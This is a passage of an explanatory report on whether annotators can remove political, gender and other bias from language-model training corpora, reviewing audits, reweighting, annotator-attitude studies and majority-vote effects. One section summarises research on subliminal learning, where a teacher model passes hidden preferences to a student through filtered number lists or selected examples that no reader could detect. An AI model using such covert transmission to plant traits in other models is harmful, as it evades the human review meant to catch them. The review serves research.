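A labelled sample also can't show that a model got its views from its own corpus. The stances of the four pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model would match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result is not causal. A causal test would mean changing the political mix of a corpus, training a new model on it and checking whether the model's answers changed.

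### Small languages disappear in an average

A random sample of a whole corpus contains very little of its smaller parts. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. A sample drawn across all languages might include only a handful of Uyghur pages, so we could learn almost nothing from it about the content of Uyghur pages in general. Sampling each language separately solves this problem.

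In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) used labelled samples to assess five large multilingual datasets. They recruited 51 volunteers, who together knew about 70 languages, and drew about 100 random lines per language from each dataset. The volunteers marked whether each line was real text in the right language and, in the three translation datasets, whether the translation was correct. They also flagged offensive and pornographic text.

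Of the 205 language samples, 15 had no correct lines, and in 87, fewer than half the lines were usable. Much of the text labelled Hawaiian in the mC4 dataset was actually Twi, a language of Ghana. When half the lines are correct, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is too wide to compare two decent datasets but narrow enough to spot a worthless one. If none of the 100 lines is correct, the share of correct lines in the whole dataset is probably below 3%.

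Overall averages had hidden these failures. Kreutzer and colleagues found that 72% of the sampled text in mC4 was correct when they gave every language equal weight, and 93% when they weighted each language by its amount of text. The second figure is higher because the eight largest languages, which make up more than 63% of the dataset, were nearly faultless. Neither figure describes mC4 exactly, because the volunteers had concentrated on the smallest languages.

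The audit was also quick. A native speaker could check 100 well-formed English lines in under two minutes, though an unfamiliar language could take two hours. People who didn't know a language could often still help. In one dataset, they agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was correct. Judging prejudice would require much better knowledge of the language. The results cover datasets released by 2021 and may not hold for newer ones, but developers could repeat the audit on each new release.

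Repairing the datasets was much harder than auditing them. Kreutzer and colleagues tried an automatic language filter on the worst parts of one translation dataset. The median share of correct text rose from 14% to 44%, but the filter also removed more than three quarters of the correct sentences. For Lingala, the share of correct text rose from 8% to 80%, but the dataset shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000.

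Measuring a political slant doesn't remove it either. A developer who wanted an equal balance of left and right, which Ceron and colleagues don't argue for, would get little direct help from their sample. They identified 18,196 left-leaning documents in Dolma 3. If the same share holds across the 3.15 billion web documents behind the corpus, there are about 120 million more, and deleting the ones in the sample would make no noticeable difference. To remove or reweight the rest, the developer would need a label for every document.

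## Can bias be seen one document at a time?

Even if annotators could read every document in a corpus and label each one correctly, the trained model could still pick up a good deal of bias. Annotators judge documents one at a time, while a model learns frequencies across the whole corpus, and these can be lopsided even when each document is fair.

Take 1,000 accurate biographies of engineers, 850 of men and 150 of women. None disparages anyone or suggests that either sex is better at the job, so an annotator looking for prejudice should pass all 1,000. Now suppose each biography contains the words "the engineer said that", followed by "he" or "she". If a model gives "he" a probability p and "she" the rest, its average training penalty on these words is:

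average penalty = −0.85 × log(p) − 0.15 × log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, a model that treats the sexes equally has a penalty of 0.69. The lowest possible penalty is 0.42, at p = 0.85. Training therefore pushes the model towards 85%, a figure that appears in none of the biographies.

The model's own writing can be even more lopsided. A program that always picks the most probable word would write "he" every time. Many programs instead pick words at random, favouring the more probable ones to a degree set by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, a probability of 85% becomes 92%.

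### Measuring associations across a corpus

The simplest way to find such a skew is to count which words occur together. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, take the texts that mention an occupation and count the male words in them, such as "he" and "him", and the female ones:

women's share = female words / (female words + male words)

They then measure how far this share is from one half. If the 1,000 biographies use gendered words equally often, the women's share is 0.15 and the distance is 0.35.

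A low share of female words near mentions of engineering can mean that women are rarely linked to engineering, or just that the corpus rarely mentions women. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reports that male words made up 2.07% of a 100-million-word corpus of children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and similar text, while female words made up 1.03%. An occupation with no particular link to either sex would therefore appear with about two male words for every female one. *SPAGBias* (Su, Lou and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by adjusting its counts for how common the gendered words are overall. After this adjustment, female words in C4 still occurred disproportionately often with private spaces, and male words with public ones.

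Embedding association tests can also detect indirect links. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, which a program learns from the words that tend to surround it, so words with similar surroundings get similar numbers. "Engineer" could end up close to "he" because both often appear near "workshop", even if they seldom share a sentence. The test gives each word a score:

association = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

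The test then compares the average scores of two groups of words, such as words for careers and words for family life, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores. Psychologists look for similar associations in people by timing how fast they sort words into categories. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, cites several studies in which word representations learned from ordinary text had associations similar to those found in people. But Thaler and colleagues point out that embedding scores may not correlate strongly with how a model behaves on real tasks.

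### Do the counts predict what a model writes?

Thaler and colleagues compared counts from Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo model, with the model's own writing. They sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male words, led by "homemaker" at 84.8%. They then had the model continue openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...", and classified each continuation as male or female if it contained gendered words of only one kind.

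The average distance from equal shares was 0.25 in the corpus and 0.35 in the model's writing. For architecture and engineering, it rose from 0.31 to 0.38. The overall averages seem to give every occupation equal weight, because averaging the 22 published sector scores gives a smaller rise, from 0.20 to 0.26. Some of the rise may also come from the counting method, which discards continuations with both male and female words. This leaves the more one-sided ones, which would increase the distance even if the model had exactly matched its corpus.

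In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether such counts cause the behaviour. They took documents that mentioned occupations for which a partly trained OLMo 2 model showed a gender bias, swapped the pronouns to the less stereotypical sex, and repeated that stretch of training. They measured how well each model identified whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The original model did better when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. Retraining narrowed this gap in both sizes of model they tried, and for both male and female stereotypes.

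An annotator would have had no reason to make those edits. They reduced bias across the collection, but many of them made a true sentence false. A document about a male developer, for example, now called him "she".

Correcting the gender counts for a few occupations may not be enough, however. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, a 2025 study of speech translation, found that the gender that models gave a term did not closely match how often that term was masculine or feminine in their training data. The data's overall lean towards masculine forms did influence the models.

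Later training can also shift the balance. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had Olmo 3 write stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't specify their sex. The odds that the model wrote about a woman were 3.14 times as high after the final stage of tuning as before tuning. For instance, if women had appeared in half the stories before, they would appear in 76% after. Yet the examples used in the first tuning stage contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and mostly associated these occupations with men. Tuning raised the share of women across occupations, but stereotypes remained, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be female.

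### What deletion leaves out

Deleting biased documents does not add groups or views that a corpus lacks. In the corpus that Trhlik and colleagues examined, terms related to Muslims made up 0.007% of the text, or about 7,000 words in 100 million. If some of the passages containing these terms are hostile, removing those passages could make the model's output less hostile, but it would also leave the model with even less text about Muslims to learn from.

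Deleting the documents that annotators reject also doesn't change the balance among those they approve. They approve all 1,000 biographies, so the ratio stays at 850 men to 150 women. Deleting fair biographies of men would change the ratio, but it would also remove the information they contain about bridges and engines.

A collection of documents can also lack context. A thousand accurate biographies of engineers, most of them men, might never mention that engineering schools once refused to admit women. Without that history, a model could more easily learn from the imbalance that men are better suited to the work. Deleting documents can't fix this, because the missing explanation has to be added.

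### What would the right balance be?

One possible target is women's actual share of each occupation, which researchers often take from labour statistics. But the developer would have to choose a country and a year, and the biographies may cover two centuries. Another target is equal shares, which Thaler and colleagues use as their reference point. A third is to remove only the link between sex and occupation, so that women's share among engineers matches their share among all biographies. Thaler and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographical entries are about women. If the collection as a whole has a similar share, a set of engineers' biographies with 15% women is already close to this third target.

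The table applies each target to the 1,000 biographies, assuming that women are 20% of working engineers and 18% of the subjects of all biographies. As the fourth column shows, a developer could give each woman's biography more weight in training instead of deleting men's biographies.

| Target | Women's share | Men's biographies to delete | Or weight for each woman's biography | What annotators would record |
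|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's workforce | 20% | 250 | 1.4 | Sex, occupation, country and period |
| Equal shares | 50% | 700 | 5.7 | Sex and occupation |
| Same share as in all biographies | 18% | 167 | 1.2 | Sex, in biographies of people in every occupation |

The target also affects how annotators should treat a sentence such as "Most engineers are men." If the corpus is meant to reflect the workforce, they only need to check that the sentence is accurate. If the target is equal shares, whoever writes the guidelines has to decide whether a true statement about an imbalance counts as bias. An annotator also can't tell from reading a biography of a man whether the corpus should include it, because that depends on how many such biographies the corpus already has.

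Targets are harder to set for opinions. Ceron and colleagues' samples leaned left, but they consider true neutrality impossible because giving every opinion an equal opportunity could mean including defenses of Nazism. Setting a target therefore requires someone to decide which views should be represented.

The right target may also depend on what the model is for. Su and colleagues distinguish normative tasks, in which a model should stay neutral between the sexes, from descriptive ones, in which it should reflect the real distribution. They gave one task of each kind to three older models. In the normative task, the models recommended facilities for neighbourhoods with mostly male or mostly female residents, and cited links between gender and places as a reason in 52.5% to 94.5% of answers, depending on the model. In the descriptive task, they described the typical users of places such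 as beauty salons and sports fields. Their answers matched real tendencies only 5% to 20% of the time, mostly because they avoided mentioning gender. Changing the ratio of men to women in a corpus seems unlikely to fix both the stereotyping in the first task and the excessive neutrality in the second. Gadhia and colleagues compare their model with American labour statistics but explicitly decline to treat those figures as a target.

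### Traits that no reader could find

Some text can pass on a preference without containing anything a reader would recognise as related to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out any explicit reference to the animal, they trained a second model, the student, on the lists. The student often came to prefer the same animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with a filter that rejected everything except three-digit numbers and separators, and the preference still transferred.

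Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student shared a base model, meaning that both started from the same trained network. They found no transfer between models with independent starting points. Their explanation is that imitating any of the teacher's output moves the student's internal settings towards the teacher's, which transfers the preference only if both models started from the same place.

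*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) suggests that a shared base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. The study compared students with control models trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the animal more than every control did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting points and had seen their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

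Tang and colleagues also tested where the preference was hidden. They counted how often the biased teacher used each number, then replaced the numbers in an unbiased model's lists with random ones drawn at those frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In small Pythia models, the new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, so much of the preference was in the frequencies across the whole collection, which a reader could not see from any single list. In OLMo models, the new lists produced only 5% to 36% of the effect.

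*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, a 2026 paper, describes a method that passes on a trait by selecting existing examples according to how well they agree with a biased teacher model, so the teacher doesn't have to write any of the text. An annotator could approve every example and still miss the bias in the selection.

The effect may be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small add-on to the student instead of the whole network, though Tang and colleagues later found it with full training too. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one test, a student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when given the instructions used in training, but in only 13% when given no instructions.

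These experiments mostly involved harmless preferences, and the students trained on text from a single teacher. A web corpus mixes text from millions of people and many models, and a new model doesn't start from the same network as the models that generated some of its training text, so the effect is probably much weaker in web-scale training. It matters more when developers tune a model on text from a closely related model.

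### Labels for reweighting

Some bias does sit in identifiable texts. Annotators can find these, though whether removing them makes a model less biased is a separate question. They can also record facts about fair documents, such as whom a biography is about. Adding up these labels gives each group's share of the corpus, and the developer can then change how much each group counts in training:

weight = target share / current share

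To give women and men equal shares, the developer weights each biography of a woman by 0.50 / 0.15 = 3.33 and each biography of a man by 0.50 / 0.85 = 0.59. They don't have to delete any biographies or label any of them as biased.

Adding text is another option. Trhlik and colleagues copied every sentence that contained a gendered word and swapped the gender in the copy, which made the corpus about 59% larger. A small model trained on the result was less biased than one trained on the original. Duplicating the same number of randomly chosen sentences reduced bias only slightly, so the gender balance mattered more than the extra text.

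Reweighting requires a group label for every relevant document, and some labels are hard to assign. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of about 200 million people in a dataset of captioned images. When two people labelled 648 of the images by hand, they agreed on ethnicity with a kappa of only 0.654. Text may offer even fewer clues. Gadhia and colleagues generated stories about people whose sex they had specified, and 15.9% of the stories were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns.

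Balancing several characteristics at once makes the problem harder. Combining the 220 occupations in Thaler and colleagues' study with two sexes and the seven ethnic categories that Girrbach and colleagues used would give 3,080 groups. Many would have only a few documents, which the model would see repeatedly if they were given more weight. Others would have none, so reweighting could not increase their share.

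## Do annotators' own views change the labels?

Annotators with different beliefs may disagree about whether a text is prejudiced. A majority vote would remove many of these disagreements if they were random, but if they follow annotators' politics or attitudes to race, the labels will depend on whom the developer hires.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested whether annotators' own views affect their labels in two studies of American crowdworkers. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing (for example, "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference"). Five used African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swearing aimed at nobody in particular. Participants rated how offensive and how racist each post was,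 then answered questions about their own beliefs. The researchers did not define "offensive" or "racist" because they wanted to know how people perceived the posts.

One set of questions, from an established psychological scale, measured what Sap and colleagues call racist beliefs, meaning denial that racial inequality exists or resentment of racial minorities. The table shows how these beliefs and other attitudes correlated with each person's average rating of the five anti-Black posts.

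| Annotator's attitude | Correlation with racism ratings | Correlation with offensiveness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | −0.51 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.47 | −0.39 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | −0.37 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | 0.45 |

Annotators' scores on the racist-beliefs scale account for about a third of the variation in their average racism ratings (r = −0.57, r² = 0.33). Annotators' race mattered much less. Black annotators rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average and white annotators at 3.59, and the two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly.

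The choice of posts may explain part of the strong correlation. One post plays down anti-Black racism by comparing it to the past treatment of Italians, which is close to the denial that the scale measures. Some participants were in effect rating their own opinions, which few people would call racist. The correlation might be weaker for cruder posts, but the test is realistic because annotators cleaning a web corpus would also encounter opinions they share.

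### Text in African American English

In the first study, annotators' views were at most weakly related to how they rated the dialect posts. Annotators with higher racist-beliefs scores were slightly more likely to rate the posts as racist (r = 0.09), and none of the measured traits predicted how offensive annotators found the posts.

For the second study, Sap and colleagues imitated an ordinary labelling project. They recruited 173 people to rate 571 posts from two existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. This time conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The difference in racism ratings was larger for posts containing a form of the n-word that many Black speakers use among themselves. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, annotators' race made no difference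 to their ratings of the dialect posts in either study.

Annotators with stronger racist beliefs still tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist, but the link looked weaker, with a regression coefficient of −0.19. The two studies are hard to compare directly because the second used a different statistical model and measured each attitude with a single question, which is less reliable than a full scale.

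These results mean that annotators' views could distort a corpus in two ways. A mostly conservative pool of annotators would tend to keep more anti-Black text and remove more text written in a dialect that many Black people use.

Sap and colleagues also checked whether scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, matched some annotators' ratings more closely than others'. On anti-Black posts, its scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of people low in them. Sap and colleagues suggest that the tool underestimates the toxicity of such posts, as people high in racist beliefs do. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056) and they describe the comparison as a pilot. A correlation also measures only whether two sets of scores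 rise and fall together, not whether one set is too low. The results for African American English were clearer. Perspective's scores matched women's racism ratings better than men's, and matched the ratings of people who believe in one "correct" English better than those of people who don't.

### Political slant

Annotators also disagree about political bias, even when told to ignore their own politics. In *MBIC*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) had 784 Americans label 1,700 sentences from news articles as biased or impartial, with ten people judging each sentence. The instructions gave examples and asked annotators to leave their preferences aside, and annotators had to pass a test question before starting. Their agreement was only 0.21, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. On 149 sentences, there was no majority label.

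Agreement was higher among annotators with similar politics, particularly among liberals. Liberals were also the largest group, so they had the most influence on the majority labels. Politics probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because annotators saw each sentence without its article and often had to guess at the context.

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how annotators' politics can affect their labels. Annotators read 300 articles without knowing which outlet had published them, and marked passages likely to change a reader's feelings about a politician or another main figure. Two people labeled each article separately and then discussed their labels. These discussions revealed that annotators had sometimes marked a policy they disliked as negative bias. A liberal annotator, for instance, might mark a politician's support for an anti-abortion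 law. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

The discussions helped annotators correct such mistakes. They had three outlets' reports of every event, so they could check whether another outlet had included the same detail, a sign that it was relevant background. The overlap between two annotators' markings of slanted factual content was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the overlap between one annotator's markings and the agreed version was 0.70. Some of this increase was inevitable, because the agreed version came from the annotators' own markings. The method would also be hard to use on a web corpus, where an annotator would rarely have two other accounts of the same event.

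Partisans tend to see news coverage as unfair to their own side, which communication researchers call the hostile media effect. Chang (2024), in *EVINCE*, re-examined ratings that Budak, Goel and Rao had published in 2016, using 619 articles about political scandals that both Democrats and Republicans had rated. Each group saw coverage of its own party's scandals as more negatively biased than the other group did, by about one step on a five-point scale, such as the difference between "neutral" and "weak negative". If a developer used mostly Democratic annotators and deleted the articles they called negatively biased, the corpus would probably lose more reporting on Democratic scandals than on Republican ones.

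The effect can be much smaller when the question is narrower. Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, asked 398 people whether statements from the news expressed the view that global warming is a serious concern. Eight people judged each of 2,050 statements. Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to answer "agree". Luo and colleagues had expected a difference in this direction because they thought people who doubt global warming would be quicker to think a statement exaggerated the threat. Annotators' politics probably affect their answers less when they are asked what a statement means than when they are asked whether it is biased.

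### Evidence that annotators' traits matter little

Other researchers find that annotators' traits explain very little about their labels. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four datasets of offensive, hateful or toxic text. In two of them, no annotator trait had a detectable effect on its own.

Maurer and colleagues treated individuals differently from much earlier work, giving every annotator and every text its own baseline in the model. In POPQUORN, one of these two datasets, 262 people gave 13,036 offensiveness ratings, or about 50 each. If three of the oldest annotators happened to be strict, their 150 high ratings could, without individual baselines, look like strong evidence that older people take more offence. Pei and Jurgens, who created the dataset, had reported effects of annotators' traits in 2023. Maurer and colleagues found none, and they think the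 individual baselines may explain the difference.

Some traits mattered only in combination with something else. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, older conservatives gave lower hate speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Averaging over all older annotators would hide these differences because they go in opposite directions.

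Interactions need careful checking because the models allowed for up to 5,264 possible effects. One interaction, between Hindu annotators and non-standard words, arose only because of which annotators happened to rate which posts. When Maurer and colleagues split the annotators of a third dataset, D3CODE, into two similar halves, only about half of the detected effects appeared in both.

In the remaining datasets, some attitudes had effects on their own. In D3CODE, ratings varied with how much annotators valued protecting vulnerable people. In the fourth dataset, the two consistent predictors were whether annotators minded seeing a particular comment and whether they wanted it removed. This isn't surprising, because both questions are very close to asking whether the comment is toxic.

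Annotators' traits may still have influenced the labels in the first two datasets, even though no main effects appeared there. The model is designed to push small or uncertain effects towards zero, an approach Maurer and colleagues call conservative. This helps avoid false positives, but it can miss a small effect.

### Does the text explain 92% of the variation?

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) estimate a much larger influence for the text in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*. They analysed tweets, each labelled as sexist or not by six people, and attribute 92% of the variation in labels to the tweets and the other 8% to demographic traits and unexplained error.

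Their published variances suggest a different division. The model estimated a variance of 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between annotators and 0.30 between the two languages. A model of this type also has a fixed leftover variance of π²/3, or 3.29. The 92% is what results from counting everything except the leftover variance:

(33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30) / (33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30 + 3.29) = 92.3%

The 92% therefore includes differences between annotators. Tweets account for 79% of the variance and annotators for 13%, so the tweets still matter far more. The remaining 8% is leftover variance. It can't serve as an estimate of demographic influence, because the calculation doesn't include the effects of demographic traits. The study also didn't collect data on annotators' politics.

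Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct estimate in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. They measured only the variation between people who rated the same text, which removes the influence of the text itself. Across three datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of this variation. Pairs of annotators agreed 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, and belonging to the same demographic group changed that rate by at most 3.1 percentage points.

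Individual annotators differ from each other much more than demographic groups do. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on five datasets to predict how a particular person would rate a text. The predictions improved a good deal when the model was given an ID for each annotator, which let it learn that person's habits. Adding age, gender, race and education also seemed to help, but mainly for annotators whose combination of traits was unique and so identified them just as an ID would. The four traits barely improved predictions for people who weren't in the training data.

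Those datasets don't answer the question for politics, which was not one of the four traits. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 analysis by Deng and colleagues that included political leaning. That analysis covered eight datasets and also found that observable traits explained only a limited part of the differences between annotators.

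*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), a study of posts about the 2024 American election, also found that most associations were small. Annotators decided whether each post contained conspiracy theories, hate speech, satire, sensationalism or speculation. The strongest association was between ideology and the "speculation" label, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. For conspiracy theories it was 0.06. However, the study had only 34 annotators, three of them Republicans, and its tests treated every rating as independent. With so few people, one Republican's unusual ratings could look like a difference between parties.

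### Why the results seem to conflict

Some of the conflict disappears once we ask what each percentage measures. The correlation of −0.57 in the first study by Sap and colleagues used each person's average over five posts, while the figure of 6.2% concerns single labels. Averaging makes a consistent influence easier to see. Suppose a trait explains 6% of the variation in single ratings, and the other 94% changes independently from post to post. An average over five posts reduces this other part to a fifth of its size, or 18.8, so the trait now explains:

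6 / (6 + 18.8) = 24%

This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49. The real increase would be smaller, because some people are stricter on every post and averaging doesn't remove that difference. Even so, the same influence can look negligible in one analysis and substantial in another.

The results also depend on which traits a study measures. Most of the studies that found little effect looked at age, gender, race and education. Sap and colleagues also found only modest differences by race, and their strongest results were for beliefs about racism and hate speech. A developer who balanced a panel by race and gender could still end up with annotators who mostly shared the same beliefs.

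The third difference is in the texts. Nearly everyone, whatever their politics, would flag a page of racial abuse and pass a recipe. Annotators' traits can only affect the labels where people are unsure or divided, so a dataset full of easy cases will make the average effect look small.

An annotator's trait can matter a great deal for some tweets and still explain little of the variation in labels across all of them. Mohammadi and colleagues found that, with other traits held equal, the odds that a Latino annotator called a tweet sexist were 0.46 times those for a white annotator. If a white annotator had a 50% chance of calling a particular tweet sexist, a similar Latino annotator would have a 32% chance. If the white annotator's chance were 99%, the Latino annotator's would be 98%. The gap is smaller in the second case because of the type of model they used, so this example illustrates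 the point but isn't independent evidence for it.

The subject of a text also matters. Orlikowski and colleagues note that differences between groups seem to be largest when the text is about the annotators themselves, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments. In the election data, annotators agreed less about speculation than about conspiracy theories, and ideology was more strongly associated with the speculation label. They agreed even less about satire, but their party made no notable difference to that label, so a text can be hard to judge for reasons unrelated to politics.

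Simple rules or classifiers can already catch many obvious cases of bias, so a developer would mostly need human judgement for contested texts, such as polite arguments against immigration, hostile reports about a politician, or jokes in dialect. Annotators' beliefs are also most likely to change the labels on these texts.

### How a slight lean survives a majority vote

Imagine 1,000 articles that criticise the left and 1,000 that criticise the right, all so borderline that an even-handed annotator would have a 50% chance of flagging each one. Now suppose that all the annotators lean slightly left, so that each has a 55% chance of flagging an article that criticises the left and a 45% chance of flagging one that criticises the right.

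With three annotators per article, the chance that a majority flags an article is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

where p is the chance that one annotator flags it. For p = 0.55, this comes to 57.5%, so the vote has made the lean larger. The table compares this with random slips on clear cases, where each annotator independently chooses the wrong label 10% of the time.

| Annotators per text | Wrong majority label from random slips | Flagged articles that criticise the left | Flagged articles that criticise the right | Gap, in percentage points |
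|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 10 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 57.5% | 42.5% | 15 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 59.3% | 40.7% | 19 |
| 11 | 0.03% | 63.3% | 36.7% | 27 |

Adding annotators almost eliminates random errors in the majority label but increases its bias. A larger panel's majority depends less on chance and more on its members' views, and these annotators all tend to think the same way.

If the developer deletes everything that a majority of eleven annotators flags, 367 of the articles criticising the left and 633 of those criticising the right will remain. The collection was balanced before the annotators tried to remove bias from it. Even-handed annotators would also have disagreed about many individual articles, but would have left about 500 of each kind.

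The lean in this example would be hard to notice in the labels. Suppose half the annotators leaned left by five points and the other half leaned right by the same amount. Their politics would explain 1% of the variation in the labels on a given article, well below the maximum of 6.2% that Wang, Zhang and colleagues found for demographic traits. Politics could therefore explain almost none of the variation in single labels even if a panel drawn from one side tilted the corpus.

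Real panels are rarely so uniform. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, 59% of participants were liberal and 29% were conservative. If these two groups leaned by five points in opposite directions and everyone else was even-handed, the whole pool would lean by 1.5 points. Panels of eleven drawn at random would flag 54% of the articles that criticise the left and 46% of those that criticise the right. A mixed pool would therefore narrow the gap from 27 points to 8, even without an exact balance, which may be difficult to achieve.

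The lean that Luo and colleagues measured was smaller than the one in the main example. If other annotators had a 50% chance of answering "agree" to a borderline statement about global warming, Republicans would have a 52.5% chance. By majority vote, a panel of eleven Republicans would then label about 57% of such statements "agree", compared with 50% for a panel of eleven other annotators.

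## Can a neutral panel be assembled?

Annotators with no political views would be hard to find, and they might not be much use for labeling political text. Someone who has never followed the debate about immigration will miss slogans and coded insults that people who follow it would catch. Political moderates aren't neutral either, because they have opinions too, and what counts as moderate differs between the United States and India.

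A more realistic plan is to balance the annotators' views, for example by hiring equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. The labels as a whole might then be impartial even though each annotator would be biased.

Neutrality can also mean applying a stated rule the same way to everyone, as a referee does, but this doesn't guarantee an even result. If annotators consistently removed text that called any politician a criminal, the corpus would still lose more text about whichever party had more politicians on trial.

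Finally, a decision could count as neutral if every side finds it equally acceptable, whoever made it.

### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) makes this last idea measurable. Researchers would survey people on each side of a controversial question and ask whether a model's answer fairly includes their perspective. The best answer is the one with the highest approval that all sides reach together, which Stray calls maximum equal approval. Suppose 80% of the left and 50% of the right approve of one answer, while 62% of each side approve of another. The second is more neutral by this definition, even though its average approval is lower.

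Stray rejects some simpler definitions. A model that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments from people who were wrong. Requiring only true answers isn't enough, because a writer can mislead readers by choosing which true facts to include. Stray also considers "objectivity" too muddled a concept to help.

The proposal is for answers and would need some adapting for training text. Most documents about politics argue for one side. Few supporters of gun control would say that an opinion piece against it includes their perspective. If a developer deleted every document that failed the test, the corpus would keep encyclopedia articles and careful news reports but lose most of the arguments that partisans make.

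Surveying people about the whole collection makes more sense. For each topic, the developer could prepare several candidate mixtures, show people a sample from each, and ask whether it fairly includes their side. With 400 people on each side, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. If each person spent 42 minutes reading 20 documents of 500 words and was paid $15 an hour, surveying one mixture would cost about $8,400. Testing five mixtures on each of 100 topics would cost $4.2 million, a small fraction of the cost of reading the corpus.

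The survey would only choose the mixture, though, and producing that mixture would still require a label for every document. Someone would also have to decide what the sides are, which is fairly easy for American abortion law and much harder for the war in Syria. People who approve of a sample of documents might still dislike what a model learns from it. A developer could deal with that by training a small model on each mixture and surveying people about the models' answers, which is closer to what Stray had in mind.

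### Training and discussion

Gautam and Srinath (2024), in *Blind Spots and Biases*, list the usual ways to reduce annotators' bias, including diverse recruitment, clear guidelines, training, and discussions to align interpretations. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Crossing the Aisle*, put a lot of effort into training the six students of politics, media and related subjects they hired to annotate 304 American news articles. The students marked "partisan events", meaning those an outlet had included to help its own side, and also marked events that helped the other side.

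Before starting, the students spent two weeks practising on eight articles and revising their labels after feedback. Each then met individually with the researchers every week. Even so, their agreement on the events reached a kappa of only 0.32. If the students used each label about as often as it appears in the finished dataset, two of them gave the same label to about 67% of events, compared with the 52% expected by chance.

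Some of the disagreement was about which of several related events in a sentence was the partisan one. When Zou and colleagues measured agreement on whole sentences instead, kappa rose to 0.43. But sometimes one student thought an event helped the outlet's side and another thought it did harm. Zou and colleagues write that usually "both interpretations are valid". A third annotator chose between them, so the final label in these cases is one person's preference.

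The students agreed much more about whole articles. Shown two articles about the same story, they agreed on which was further left in 90% of cases. This task was easier because the researchers had picked pairs with clearly different politics, but the result suggests that annotators can recognise a slanted article more reliably than they can locate the slant within it. A developer who wanted to cut only the biased passages from a document would need annotators to locate the slant, which is the harder task.

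Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, report a kappa of 0.65 to 0.68 for three researchers who labelled headlines and Facebook posts about the war between Israel and Hamas. The three labelled the texts independently, then discussed their disagreements. They also held weekly consensus meetings, which may have brought their later labels closer together. The texts were shorter than news articles, and the annotators were apparently colleagues at one university in Bangladesh, so they may have agreed about much of the conflict before they began. Neither project measured agreement without the meetings, so their effect is unknown.

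For comparison, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites kappas of 0.27 for a well-known dataset of emotions and 0.46 for one of hate speech.

### Strict rules or personal opinions

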